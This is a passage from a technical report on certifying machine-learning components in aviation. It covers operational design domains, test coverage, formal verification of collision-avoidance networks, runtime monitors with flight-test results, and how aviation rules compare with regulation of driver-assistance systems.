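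Based on the latest published status, an applicant in December 2026 has only a proposed European rule and a draft standard. The first edition of the standard will cover only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for more critical functions. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA worried that the standard might not be ready in time for its rulemaking. The FAA objected that the draft focused on the development process and not enough on the model that goes into the aircraft.

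### Writing the domain as a table

EASA's guidance does not specify a format for an ODD. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a table adapted from an international standard for road vehicles. Each row names an attribute, gives its permitted values and units, and marks it as included or excluded. For a learned component, two more columns record how the values are distributed and which sensor supplies them.

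The designers begin by describing how and in what conditions people will use the system. They break the system down into functions, identify which ones a learned component will perform, and decide which aircraft-level attributes matter to each. They then restate those attributes in the form the component receives.

Werner and colleagues, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), tried this on PYCASX, an experimental system that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision. It uses neural networks to compress large tables of precalculated advice, one set for climbing or descending and another for turning. The aircraft-level domain covers altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet and speeds up to 600 knots. The vertical component uses only the difference in height between the two aircraft, not their absolute altitudes. Each can climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet a minute and the system looks 60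 seconds ahead, so that difference can be up to 10,000 feet in either direction. By the same reasoning, the horizontal range is about 122,000 feet, or 20 nautical miles, because two aircraft approaching head-on at 600 knots each would close that distance in a minute.

Werner and colleagues compare their horizontal domain with MLEAP's domain for a similar system. MLEAP is a research project on approving machine learning, and EASA uses its results. MLEAP's domain has six attributes, while theirs has 16 by their own count, though their table has 18 rows. The additions include the type of aircraft and how quickly it can turn. The aircraft type matters because MLEAP's six ranges would admit helicopter data that the designers might not want.

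The comparison also appears to contain a unit error. Werner and colleagues give MLEAP's maximum speed as 1,200 feet per minute, which is about 12 knots. The figure makes sense in feet per second, which would be about 710 knots. A similar mistake in a training set could produce the inliers that Kaakai and colleagues describe, which supports the case for a units column.

The researchers judged that their method fully met 72.2% of the EASA requirements they considered and partly met the rest. This assessment covers only documentation, since they did not collect data or train a new model. They fault MLEAP for leaving out distributions, but they fill in their own distribution column only for attributes with a constant value, because the other distributions depend on data still to be collected.

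Some of the constants are unrealistic. The table sets the pilot's reaction time at 0 seconds, as earlier research had done, and assumes no GPS error. If these values were taken literally, every real flight would be an outlier. When two aircraft are closing vertically at 10,000 feet a minute, a pilot who takes five seconds to react loses more than 800 feet of separation. Because the table states its assumptions, a reviewer can at least see them and object.

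Werner and colleagues acknowledge that the format also has limits. It can't make one attribute's range depend on several others, so it describes a box, which would include the impossible corner of the takeoff domain. It also can't express changes over time. It treats any attribute missing from the table as having no effect on the system. Designers are supposed to check that assumption afterwards, but novelty arises when it is wrong.

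### Deriving the domain from data

Some of the same researchers have developed a method that derives the domain from recorded operating conditions instead of asking experts to define it in advance (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026, *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*). This suits parameters whose limits depend on each other in complicated ways, as they often do in weather.

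Each recorded condition acts as an anchor, with a score that is 1 at the anchor and falls smoothly towards 0 with distance. For a new condition x, the method combines the scores from all N anchors:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

A condition x is inside the domain if its combined score α(x) reaches a chosen threshold. Suppose there are only two anchors, at Mach 0.20 and 0.24, and each anchor's score falls to 0.61 at a distance of Mach 0.02. At Mach 0.22 the combined score is 1 − 0.39², or about 0.85. At Mach 0.30 it is about 0.01. With a threshold of 0.5, Mach 0.22 is inside the domain and Mach 0.30 is outside.

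To set the threshold, the designers hold back some valid data and decide what share of it they are willing to exclude wrongly. If they choose 1%, the domain would leave out about one valid condition in a hundred, much like the icing envelope's 99% target. If they also have examples that must be outside the domain, the method reduces the reach of nearby anchors until all those examples are excluded.

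The resulting shape can follow curved limits or leave gaps, whereas the smallest convex outline around the data may enclose conditions that never occur. The same data always produce the same domain, regardless of order, which would help a regulator reproduce the result. Christensen and colleagues avoid using a neural network to draw the boundary, partly because that network would need its own ODD.

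The method has been tested on artificial benchmarks and a real aviation case. Under stated assumptions, the region it derives provably converges in volume to the true one. The proof concerns the shape of a domain whose parameters are already chosen. For example, if the recordings don't include air temperature, collecting more of them won't reveal that it matters.

Appendix C is an early example of a domain derived from data. The new method would have fitted the same measurements more closely, but it would still have left out freezing drizzle, because the research flights had hardly sampled it. A sensible applicant would probably have experts choose the parameters and use data to refine the shape. Werner and colleagues found it unclear whether EASA would accept an ODD based on collected data, or only one that designers had derived from the aircraft's requirements.

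## Testing coverage of the domain and monitoring its boundary

EASA's requirement for complete and representative data also applies to test data, which must cover a learned component's whole ODD. Data are complete if they include every relevant combination of conditions, and representative if each condition appears about as often as the ODD specifies. The guidance sets no threshold for either.

Representative data can still lack a condition entirely. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, compare the intended distribution with the actual one using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

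D = Σ P(x) × log(P(x)/Q(x))

P(x) is the intended share of each condition, and Q(x) is its share of the data. D is zero when the two shares match for every condition. As a rule of thumb, the researchers call a value below 0.05 excellent and one of 0.5 or more a failure. Suppose freezing drizzle should make up 1% of the data but there is none. The method replaces the zero share with one in a million to avoid dividing by zero. If everything else matches, D is about 0.08, which counts as "good", so only the completeness check would expose the gap.

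### The counting problem

To check whether tests cover the whole domain, engineers divide each parameter's range into intervals to form a grid of cells, then look for cells that no test has reached. With ten intervals per parameter, two parameters give 100 cells, five give 100,000 and twelve give a trillion. At one test per second, testing every cell would take less than two minutes, 28 hours and about 32,000 years, respectively.

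Testers can reduce the number of tests by covering every pair of parameter values instead of every full combination. Stefani and colleagues link this approach to one of EASA's objectives. Twelve parameters form 66 pairs, and each pair has 100 combinations of values, for a total of 6,600. Each test covers 66 of these combinations, so 100 tests might be enough in theory, and somewhat more in practice.

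Testing every pair of conditions can miss dangers that arise only when three occur together. Comair Flight 3272 had ice on its wings, low airspeed and retracted flaps. Three tests would cover every pair of those conditions: an iced, slow aircraft with flaps extended, an iced, fast one with flaps retracted, and a clean, slow one with flaps retracted. None of them would cover the combination that caused the crash.

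### Reducing the number of combinations

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, keep the full combinations but try to remove those that don't matter. Their method has five steps:

1. Group related parameters. For example, the type and intensity of precipitation could become one parameter, provided this doesn't hide a difference that affects safety.
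2. Find out how the remaining parameters depend on each other. Some dependencies follow from physics, while others have to come from data.
3. Use the dependencies to exclude combinations that are impossible or not critical.
4. Divide each parameter into intervals, with finer ones where small changes matter more to safety.
5. Check which cells contain at least one test, and turn the empty ones into new tests.

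The fifth step repeats until no cell is empty. Excluding combinations merely because they are unlikely would need the regulator's agreement.

The researchers tried this on VerticalCAS, an experimental system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They skipped the grouping step because there were only five parameters, and divided each continuous parameter into equal intervals.

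| Parameter | Range | Intervals at first | Intervals kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height difference | ±1,500 feet | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | ±3,200 feet a minute | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | ±3,200 feet a minute | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | 9 values | 9 | 1 |

The full grid has 55,296,000 cells. Limiting the last two variables, vertical motion and previous advisory, to a single value each cuts it to 192,000. The researchers justified this by noting that the other aircraft always flew level in their scenarios and that the previous advisory does not describe the geometry of the encounter.

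They then applied two physical constraints. The first excludes aircraft too far apart in height to come within 100 feet of each other in the time left. At 3,200 feet a minute, an aircraft covers about 533 feet in ten seconds, so with ten seconds left only height differences up to 633 feet matter. With about 26 seconds or more left, the whole range of height differences matters. The second constraint excludes aircraft that are already moving apart vertically. Together, the constraints leave 76,416 cells, about 60% fewer than before.

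The test data, 1.97 million rows from earlier simulations, filled only 6,455 of the 192,000 cells, or 3.36%, with an average of about 305 rows per filled cell. Applying the constraints reduced the total to 76,416 cells and removed more than two-thirds of the filled ones, leaving 2,001, or 2.62%. The simulations were not designed for coverage, so the low figure isn't a failure of the method, but it does show that the size of a data set is a poor measure of its coverage.

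Fixing two variables cut the grid by a factor of 288, while the physical constraints cut it by a factor of only 2.5. As a result, filling all 76,416 cells would still leave out every encounter in which the other aircraft climbs or descends, although the stated ODD includes them. The second constraint is also debatable, since a faulty network could command a safely descending aircraft to climb towards the other one.

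### What one test in a cell can establish

In this method, a cell counts as covered once it contains a single test. Stefani and colleagues are clear that coverage shows only that somebody tested there, not that the model behaves correctly. Even a test that reaches a fault reveals it only if the fault changes the output.

A VerticalCAS cell spans 30 feet of height difference, 200 feet a minute of vertical speed and one second. The line between "climb" and "descend" may run through a cell, and one test samples only one side. If the network gives wrong advice in 5% of a cell, one random test has a 95% chance of missing the faulty part, and it takes 59 to have a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. Testing all 76,416 cells this way would take about 4.5 million tests. Smaller cells reduce the problem but increase the number of cells, and no finite number of tests covers every point in a continuous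 range.

### Proofs for small collision-avoidance networks

Formal verification can prove that a network's output meets a stated condition for every input in a region. The standard example in aviation is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that even a heavily reduced version of the system's table of precalculated advice exceeds 2 gigabytes, while a current flight management computer may have 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore compressed the table into 45 small neural networks, as in PYCASX.

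Each network has 300 neurons and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five advisories, from "clear of conflict" to strong turns left or right. A property pairs a region of inputs with a rule for the output. One of the ten standard properties covers fast, nearly head-on encounters with the aircraft 1,500 to 1,800 feet apart, where the network must not advise "clear of conflict". Proving this property shows that the network always advises a turn in that region, but not that it chooses the correct one.

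The proof is possible because each neuron computes a simple function, max(0, z), which is zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Take a network with two such neurons:

y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5)

Suppose a verifier has to prove that y never exceeds 0.6 when x is between 0 and 1. Taken separately, the first term is at most 1 and the second is at least 0, so y is at most 1. That bound is too loose, so the verifier splits the range at 0.5. Below 0.5 the second term is zero, so y = x, which is at most 0.5. Above 0.5 both neurons are active, so y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. The property therefore holds for every x in the range, including values nobody tested.

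A network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of active and inactive neurons. Verifiers avoid checking most of them by proving that many neurons can't change state within the region. The first attempts on ACAS Xu took from seconds to days per query, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports a time limit of 116 seconds for each of 186 queries.

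How far verification scales depends on the size of both the network and the region being checked. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) puts the limit at a few thousand neurons because the worst-case difficulty grows so quickly. The competition included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but only to check whether small changes to particular images could alter its answer. Its benchmark for control systems covers an entire bounded range of states, using networks with only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. The ACAS Xu properties cover large regions but not the full domain.

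Proving that small changes to an input don't affect a network's answer doesn't show that the answer is correct. Two image networks in the competition classify only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. A proof also may not hold for the network as it actually runs, because many verifiers model exact arithmetic while computers round their results. Verifiers can also contain bugs, so some produce proofs that another program can check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) lists ACAS Xu as one of the few competition benchmarks to which one such tool reasonably scales.

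Christensen and colleagues use a different method, called a safety net. They compare the network with the original table at every grid point and store the correct answer wherever the two disagree. During operation, the system checks for a stored correction before using the network. In simplified collision-avoidance systems, the best networks matched at least 97% of the table. The combined system was almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for horizontal advice and more than ten times smaller for vertical advice.

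This guarantees the right answer at every grid point, but real aircraft are usually between grid points. An earlier version of the method verified whole boxes instead of points, though only for one time to closest approach and one pair of speeds. Both versions need a table of correct answers, which exists for collision avoidance but not for detecting people or runways in camera images.

### Monitoring the limits and the inputs

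A runtime monitor can stop the system from using a component in conditions nobody tested, but it can't make up for poor testing. One kind checks the listed ODD parameters, such as altitude and speed, against their limits, usually with sensors other than the one that feeds the network. Another measures how much an input differs from the training data, which can reveal a problem that none of the listed parameters describes.

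For images, a simple version of the second kind calculates a few properties, such as brightness, and rejects images whose values were rare in training. Checking each property separately can miss an odd combination. Suppose brightness and saturation usually rise together, with a correlation of 0.9. An image two standard deviations above average on both is fairly ordinary, but one that is two above on brightness and two below on saturation is very unusual, even though neither value alone is more extreme. The Mahalanobis distance, which takes correlation into account, is 2.1 for the first image and 8.9 for the second.

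### Flight tests of a person detector

The German Aerospace Center tested both kinds of monitor in October 2022 on a six-rotor drone standing in for an air taxi. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, in which a machine-learning model checked camera images for people on the landing site. The ODD allowed heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres a second and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical, inside a set area of the airfield. The team chose these limits based on the available training data and engineering judgment.

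They made twelve flights, all but the first over mannequins, recorded 6,993 images, and labelled a random sample of 587 by hand. Precision is the share of detections that were real targets, and recall is the share of targets the network found.

| Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All flights | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Inside the ODD | 0.96 | 0.87 |

The written limits therefore separated good conditions from bad ones quite well. The monitor discards the images in which the network does worst but doesn't make the network better at finding people, so something else still has to find anyone in those images. Even inside the ODD, the network missed about one mannequin in eight. An aircraft could hover and look again, which would help if the misses didn't all have the same cause.

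Monitoring reduces the detector's availability, because the detector gives no usable answer when the monitor rejects an image. These flights are a poor guide to how often that would happen in service, because six of the twelve deliberately broke at least one limit, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. A stricter cutoff would improve the remaining results but reject more images.

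On the last flight, the team put three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a blurred camera. Height, speed and angle were all normal, so a monitor of those parameters would not have detected the blur. Brightness, saturation and entropy (a measure of how varied the grey levels are) hardly changed either. But the measure of sharp edges was at most 0.01 in the blurred images and at least 0.1 in the others, so a monitor could easily tell them apart if its designers had included that measure.

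### Unfamiliar images of runways

Results from a runway detector are less encouraging. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. They used three monitors. The first checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the ODD. The second checks for unfamiliar images using the same four properties as the German monitor. The third records the range of the network's internal values during correct detections and rejects images that produce values outside that range.

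The first three columns of figures are percentages of all test images. The last is calculated from them.

| Monitor | Errors rejected | Errors accepted | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar images | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9% |
| Inside the network | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1% |
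| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the three monitors together reject about half of the errors. But the monitors also reject two in five images, so the error rate among accepted images falls only from 20.2% to 17.7%. The first two monitors do little better than rejecting images at random. The third, inside the network, achieves most of the improvement alone while rejecting about a quarter as many images.

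The German flights went far outside their limits, where the detector did much worse, while the runway network presumably handled many images just outside its own ODD. That difference would explain why the two results seem to conflict. Besides predicting errors, an ODD monitor is meant to keep the component in conditions where the applicant has evidence about its behaviour.

The monitor for unfamiliar images worked much better on images the researchers had corrupted. With moderate random noise, the network made errors on 60% of images, and the monitor rejected every image, including the 40% that the network handled correctly. With moderate frosted-glass blur, the network made errors on 38.6% of images, but the monitor accepted most of them, leaving errors on 32.7%. The internal monitor was generally weaker on corrupted images, perhaps because the corruption also affected the internal values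 it relied on. The researchers conclude that these monitors reject too many good images to be used in a safety-critical system.

Other teams are looking for better signals. In *Transparent Assessment of Automated Human Detection in Aerial Images via Explainable AI*, Narteni, Mongelli and colleagues (2025) derived readable if-then rules from image properties and used them to filter a person detector's inputs, which improved its precision and recall. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a monitor that checks whether the network's internal representation contains the information needed to locate a runway. It is meant to work alongside existing monitors.

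### What takes over, and how quickly

A monitor is useful only if something can take over when it raises an alarm. The ASTM standard F3269-21 describes a monitor that supervises a complex function and a switch that hands control to a simpler recovery function. Torens and colleagues extend this arrangement to monitoring inputs. In a NASA system analysed by He and Schumann, which uses a camera network to follow a runway centreline, the fallback can be another network or a conventional controller. In the German design, the fallback is the pilot, who sees the camera picture, a warning light and a count of recent ODD violations. The monitor was not connected to the autopilot in the flight tests.

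The ASTM standard leaves the switching threshold to the designer, who has to allow time for detection and recovery. For example, a camera-guided aircraft landing at 70 metres a second on a 3-degree slope descends about 3.7 metres a second. If the monitor needs a third of a second to confirm a problem and the pilot needs five seconds to take over, the aircraft loses about 20 metres of height. The warning must therefore come at least 20 metres above the lowest point from which the pilot can safely abandon the landing. An automatic fallback that takes over in 0.2 seconds would need only 2 metres.

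The German ODD ends 20 metres above the ground, so an aircraft has to leave it on every landing. At a descent rate of 2 metres a second, the last ten seconds would be outside the domain, and something other than the detector would have to watch for people.

Waiting for confirmation reduces false alarms. The German detector could process 15 images a second, and at that rate a monitor that wrongly rejects one image in a thousand would raise a false alarm about every 67 seconds. Requiring three rejections in a row would take 0.2 seconds and, if the errors were independent, would reduce false alarms to about one every two years. Because successive images are nearly identical, their errors are correlated, and the real improvement would be much smaller. Designers also have to prevent control from switching rapidly back and forth, and decide whether the learned component may resume control once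 conditions return to normal.

The right threshold depends on how safe the fallback is. Suppose that in 1,000 landings the network gives a dangerous output 20 times, and that the fallback fails once in 100 times it takes over. A normal setting catches 90% of the dangerous outputs and raises false alarms on 5% of the other landings. A stricter setting catches 95% but raises false alarms on 20%.

| Per 1,000 landings | Normal setting | Stricter setting |
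|---|---|---|
| Dangerous outputs caught | 18 | 19 |
| Dangerous outputs missed | 2 | 1 |
| False alarms | 49 | 196 |
| Expected fallback failures | 0.67 | 2.15 |
| Missed outputs plus fallback failures | 2.67 | 3.15 |

The stricter monitor misses fewer dangerous outputs but makes the whole system less safe, because it uses the fallback 148 more times to catch one more error. It becomes the better choice only if the fallback fails less often than about once in 148 uses.

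This calculation assumes that the fallback works equally well however often the alarm sounds, which may be reasonable for an automatic controller but not for a pilot. At the stricter setting, only about one alarm in eleven is genuine, and Voepass's crews had come to expect their performance alerts to pass. The monitor must also be dependable. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2024) point out in *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* that its development must follow strict aeronautical standards, which is easier for a few range checks than for a second learned component.

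## Where the comparison with aircraft holds and where it fails

Engineers who work on certifying learned components disagree about how much aviation's methods can help them. Kaakai and colleagues think their concepts for describing an ODD could suit other industries. But they also argue that guidance for self-driving cars can't apply directly to aircraft, because aviation has its own regulators, rules and engineering practices, and demands stricter proof. Those differences would also make it harder to apply aviation guidance to cars.

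The FAA's policy is to keep existing certification methods unless they are clearly insufficient. Bezzecchi and colleagues, however, write that machine learning challenges the foundations of certification, and they cite two industry reports that concluded traditional methods are not enough on their own. Both positions have merit, and which is stronger depends on the feature of aircraft certification being considered.

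### Finding the worst case

A few tests can cover a whole region if theory identifies the worst case. A wing that withstands 3.75 g on a test rig will also withstand 2 g in the same direction, so nobody has to test 2 g separately.

Language models don't show this kind of order. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in families of four close variants. In one question, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Given four attempts at a family, they always got at least one right. But their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants.

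The result is a little less alarming than it sounds, because the researchers built the families from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong. Ordinary easy questions should cause fewer failures. Part of the fall is also arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four attempts in a row right only 89% of the time. Even so, a strength test would be of little use if a wing that passed it had a 3% chance of breaking the next time it bore the same load.

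The failures do follow a broad pattern. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. A tester would know roughly where to look, but the hardest cases may differ between models. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gave six models 85 visual problems on which people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5 solved nine, Claude Fable 5 solved three, and there was little overlap in which problems the six models solved. This is thin evidence of a difference between models, because two models that solved nine and three problems at random would have only about a third of a problem in common on average. Newer models have also replaced the ones tested.

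Human judgment of difficulty is also an unreliable guide to where a model will fail. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), models answered 60% of beginner questions in a French quiz correctly and 48% of expert ones, so the difficulty labels had some predictive value. But on the topics where the models scored worst, they stayed close to guessing at every level, while five French speakers did gradually worse as the questions got harder. The researchers had picked those topics for the models' low scores, so some of the flatness across levels was inevitable. A tester who treated expert questions as the worst case and used only those could miss failures on beginner ones.

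Software engineers have another guide, structural coverage, which shows which parts of a program their tests have run. If no test has run the lines that handle a failed sensor, they know what to test next. This doesn't work for a neural network. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage.

The icing record weakens the contrast, because theory led engineers to the wrong critical case there too. Designers of heated wings worried most about the wettest clouds, and ATR tested ice on the underside of the wing, but the danger came from larger drops and from ice on the upper surface. In each case, the engineers' ranking of the dangers was sensible for one mechanism, but a different mechanism caused the accident.

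After the accident, engineers explained the aileron reversal, reproduced it, and could then look for the same weakness in similar aircraft. Engineers learn less from a neural network's failure because they can't tell why it failed by reading its millions of parameters. Small networks are a partial exception because formal verification can prove some of their properties across a whole region of inputs. For larger networks, the assumption that a few tests can represent a region mostly fails.

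### Choosing the variables

The speed and load diagram has two axes, and Appendix C uses only a few variables. But a colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels consists of three million numbers, and a sentence has no obvious axes.

Defenders of the comparison can answer that engineers limit the conditions in which a camera takes the picture, not the picture itself. Such limits worked fairly well for the German person detector. Aviation has also simplified something very complicated before. Appendix C uses one diameter to describe the drops in a cloud, although a cubic metre can contain a hundred million of them.

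That diameter did not account for the drizzle, but engineers then worked out from physics that they should add the spread of drop sizes. Nobody has a comparable basis for choosing which properties of an image to measure. Two photographs can have the same brightness, contrast and blur even if one shows an empty runway and the other shows a runway with a truck on it.

A missing variable can also make a domain too small. Kaakai and colleagues note that some data appear to be outside the domain only because its description lacks a parameter. For example, designers might limit a landing camera to daylight and later find that it works well at night on brightly lit runways. Without a variable for the light on the runway, they would have ruled out useful operations for no gain in safety.

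For a system that takes language as input, a developer could limit the length, language or topic of questions. The French quiz suggests that topic matters a good deal. But the developer would learn which topics the system handles badly only by testing them, and no instrument measures how far a new question is from a familiar topic. The comparison therefore holds for learned components that take a few physical measurements, holds partly for cameras, and is weakest for language.

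### What would replace the safety margin

One advantage of the 1.5 factor on structural loads is that it uses a unit common to all causes of damage. A given bending load affects a tail fin the same way whether a gust or a pilot produces it, which is why the fins in the 1991 and 1997 incidents survived rudder reversals that nobody had designed them for. The errors of a learned component have no such common unit.

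Several measures could do part of the job:

| Possible margin | What it provides | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training beyond the approved range | Experience past the limit, such as training to Mach 0.5 and approving to 0.4 | Conditions that no parameter describes |
| Resistance to small changes | The amount an input can change before the answer does | Larger changes, and answers that were wrong to begin with |
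| Statistical bound | The most the true error rate is likely to exceed the test result | Conditions unlike the tests |
| Independent fallback | A second way to do the job | Failures that nothing detects |

EASA's guidance asks applicants for a statistical bound on how well a model will perform on new data. In the simplest version, engineers run n independent tests on a finished model, using data it has never seen. With 95% confidence,

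true error rate ≤ observed error rate + √(3/(2n))

With 10,000 tests, the added term is about 1.2 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.1 points takes 1.5 million tests. The formula assumes that inputs in service come from the same mix of conditions as the tests, so it accounts for random sampling error but not for conditions missing from the tests.

An independent fallback comes closest to a structural margin, because it can work whatever caused the failure, as long as a monitor detects the failure. But according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA won't relax the rigour it expects of a learned component simply because the component is part of a larger system. No single measure replaces the 1.5 factor, and an applicant would probably need several of these together.

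### Frozen designs and frequent updates

Aviation regulators have dealt with models that change by requiring developers to freeze them. Developers usually train a network on powerful machines and then convert it to run on a small aircraft computer, and EASA expects them to show that the conversion hasn't made it worse. If the aircraft's hardware or software changes later, the developers must work out which evidence to produce again. They must also be able to trace each version of the model to the data and training run that produced it.

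The comparison therefore holds for any developer willing to accept these terms, but the testing is slow. At one test a second, the 4.5 million tests for the reduced VerticalCAS grid would take 52 days. A developer that released a new version every month would not finish testing one version before releasing the next, unless it ran many tests at once. By contrast, an aircraft type can stay in service for decades. The Voepass aircraft that crashed in 2024 belonged to a type that the FAA first approved in 1989.

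Updating a network also makes its earlier service record weaker evidence. When an aircraft manufacturer cites a similar fleet's record to EASA, engineers can compare the two wings. Showing that two versions of a network are similar is much harder, because retraining can change all the weights at once. Two versions could have the same average score but fail on different questions.

Freezing a design also has a drawback. The FAA's rule on rudder reversals covers new designs but leaves older ones in service unchanged, whereas a software developer can send a correction to every user overnight. Aircraft designs can still change after certification. ATR has altered its wings, de-icing boots and performance monitor since the first deliveries, and regulators decide how much of the original evidence each change affects. Regulators could use the same approach for models, but they would need a way to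 tell a minor change from a major one. Until they have one, full retesting is the safer default for any model that could kill people.

### Binding limits and driver assistance

An airline may not fly an aircraft outside the limits in its manual, and a regulator can restrict a whole fleet at once, as the FAA did with the ATRs after the Roselawn crash. Partial driving automation (SAE Level 2), which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road, has no comparable rules. Manufacturers also state where drivers should use these systems, but often leave it to drivers to comply.

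On May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S using the company's Autopilot system hit a semitrailer near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The NTSB's official report is *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). Tesla had warned owners not to use Autopilot on divided roads with occasional intersections, such as this one, but its software allowed automated steering there at up to 90 mph, according to BloombergNEF. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said Tesla had let the driver use the system "outside of the environment for which it was designed" (Fortune, 2017).

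The NTSB made three recommendations about confining such systems to their design conditions:

- Six manufacturers should build in safeguards that prevent use in other conditions. An NTSB table reproduced by the car site autoevolution names Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Volvo.
- Two trade associations should tell their members how important these safeguards are.
- The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, should develop a way to verify that manufacturers had installed them.

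Sumwalt thought manufacturers could use GPS maps to enforce the limits, according to the broadcaster KQED. Tesla responded that its technology was still evolving and that Autopilot improved safety overall. The company had already shortened the time before the car warns a driver whose hands are off the wheel, and made the timing depend partly on the road, according to ETSC's *US report urges better safeguards for automated cars following Tesla crash investigation*. An earlier warning may help, but it doesn't prevent drivers from using Autopilot on roads outside the limits.

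Ford made no Level 2 cars in 2017, so the NTSB did not address Ford. Ford's later BlueCruise system used maps to restrict hands-free driving to approved highways, as the NTSB had asked other carmakers to do. But the hands-on version works on most roads with suitable lane markings, at up to 113 mph.

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system, hit stationary vehicles at night, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia, killing three people. Both Fords were on highways approved for the system. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) found that the Philadelphia car was doing about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, which gave it more than two and a half times the kinetic energy it would have had at the speed limit. The work zone's curves and narrowed lanes were still within BlueCruise's operational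 design domain.

Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control is designed to ignore stationary vehicles, because at long range it might mistake a sign or a bridge for a car and brake without cause. Ford also told investigators that it would not expect automatic emergency braking to recognise a stationary vehicle in conditions like these. The written domain described the road but not the stationary objects that might be on it. This omission resembles what is called a missing parameter for learned components, except that Ford knew about the weakness.

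Ford relied on the driver to fill the gap and on a camera to check that the driver was watching. In San Antonio, the driver looked at the road for only one of the last five seconds, in three short glances. Each glance reset the camera's five-second timer.

By March 2026, more than eight years after the first recommendations, the NTSB found substantial differences between manufacturers. Some still relied on drivers to stay within the limits. It also found no comprehensive guidelines or industry best practices for Level 2 systems, and asked the US Department of Transportation to write some. It asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use and to reduce how far drivers can exceed the speed limit.

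Ford said it would give the recommendations "serious consideration" and noted that alcohol had impaired one of the two drivers, Shepardson reported for Reuters. NHTSA said it would review them and had three open investigations of BlueCruise. NHTSA (2020) replied to the 2017 request for a method of verification after the NTSB had repeated it. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* gives no closing date for that request, although the NTSB appears to have closed the one to the trade associations in 2024. On a related 2017 recommendation about monitoring drivers' attention, the NTSB rates five manufacturers' responses acceptable and one unacceptable, but has closed none of the six.

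The NTSB can't force anyone to act, in aviation or on the roads, and the FAA turned down or delayed several of the NTSB's icing recommendations. But an aircraft manufacturer needs the FAA's approval before it can sell a design, while US carmakers certify their own compliance with federal standards. None of those standards covers partial automation.

Aviation's advantage over cars in reporting is smaller than it first appears. NHTSA requires manufacturers to report certain crashes, but the NTSB concluded that the resulting data are probably incomplete, partly because manufacturers can be slow to learn of a crash. No federal rule requires a car to record what its partial automation was doing, whereas investigators could reconstruct Flight 2283's last alerts to the second. Aviation's weakness was in what people chose to report. ATR's analyses of the early incidents may never have reached the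 FAA, and Voepass's crews left faults out of the log. Aviation's recorders and its regulators' power to restrict a fleet support the comparison better than its reporting rules do.

Driverless cars, which have no human driver to take over, face somewhat firmer control in certain states. Developers may send NHTSA safety self-assessments, but these are voluntary and NHTSA doesn't evaluate them, so some states set their own requirements. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on November 11, 2026, after several had entered construction zones despite corrective action following similar incidents in May. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the state added this restriction to Waymo's existing permit and that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets.

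### Bounds for general-purpose models

A regulator with all the powers of an aviation authority would still have to decide what limits to set. This is especially hard for a general-purpose model, which can answer questions, write software and interpret images, because its developer can't list all its uses in advance.

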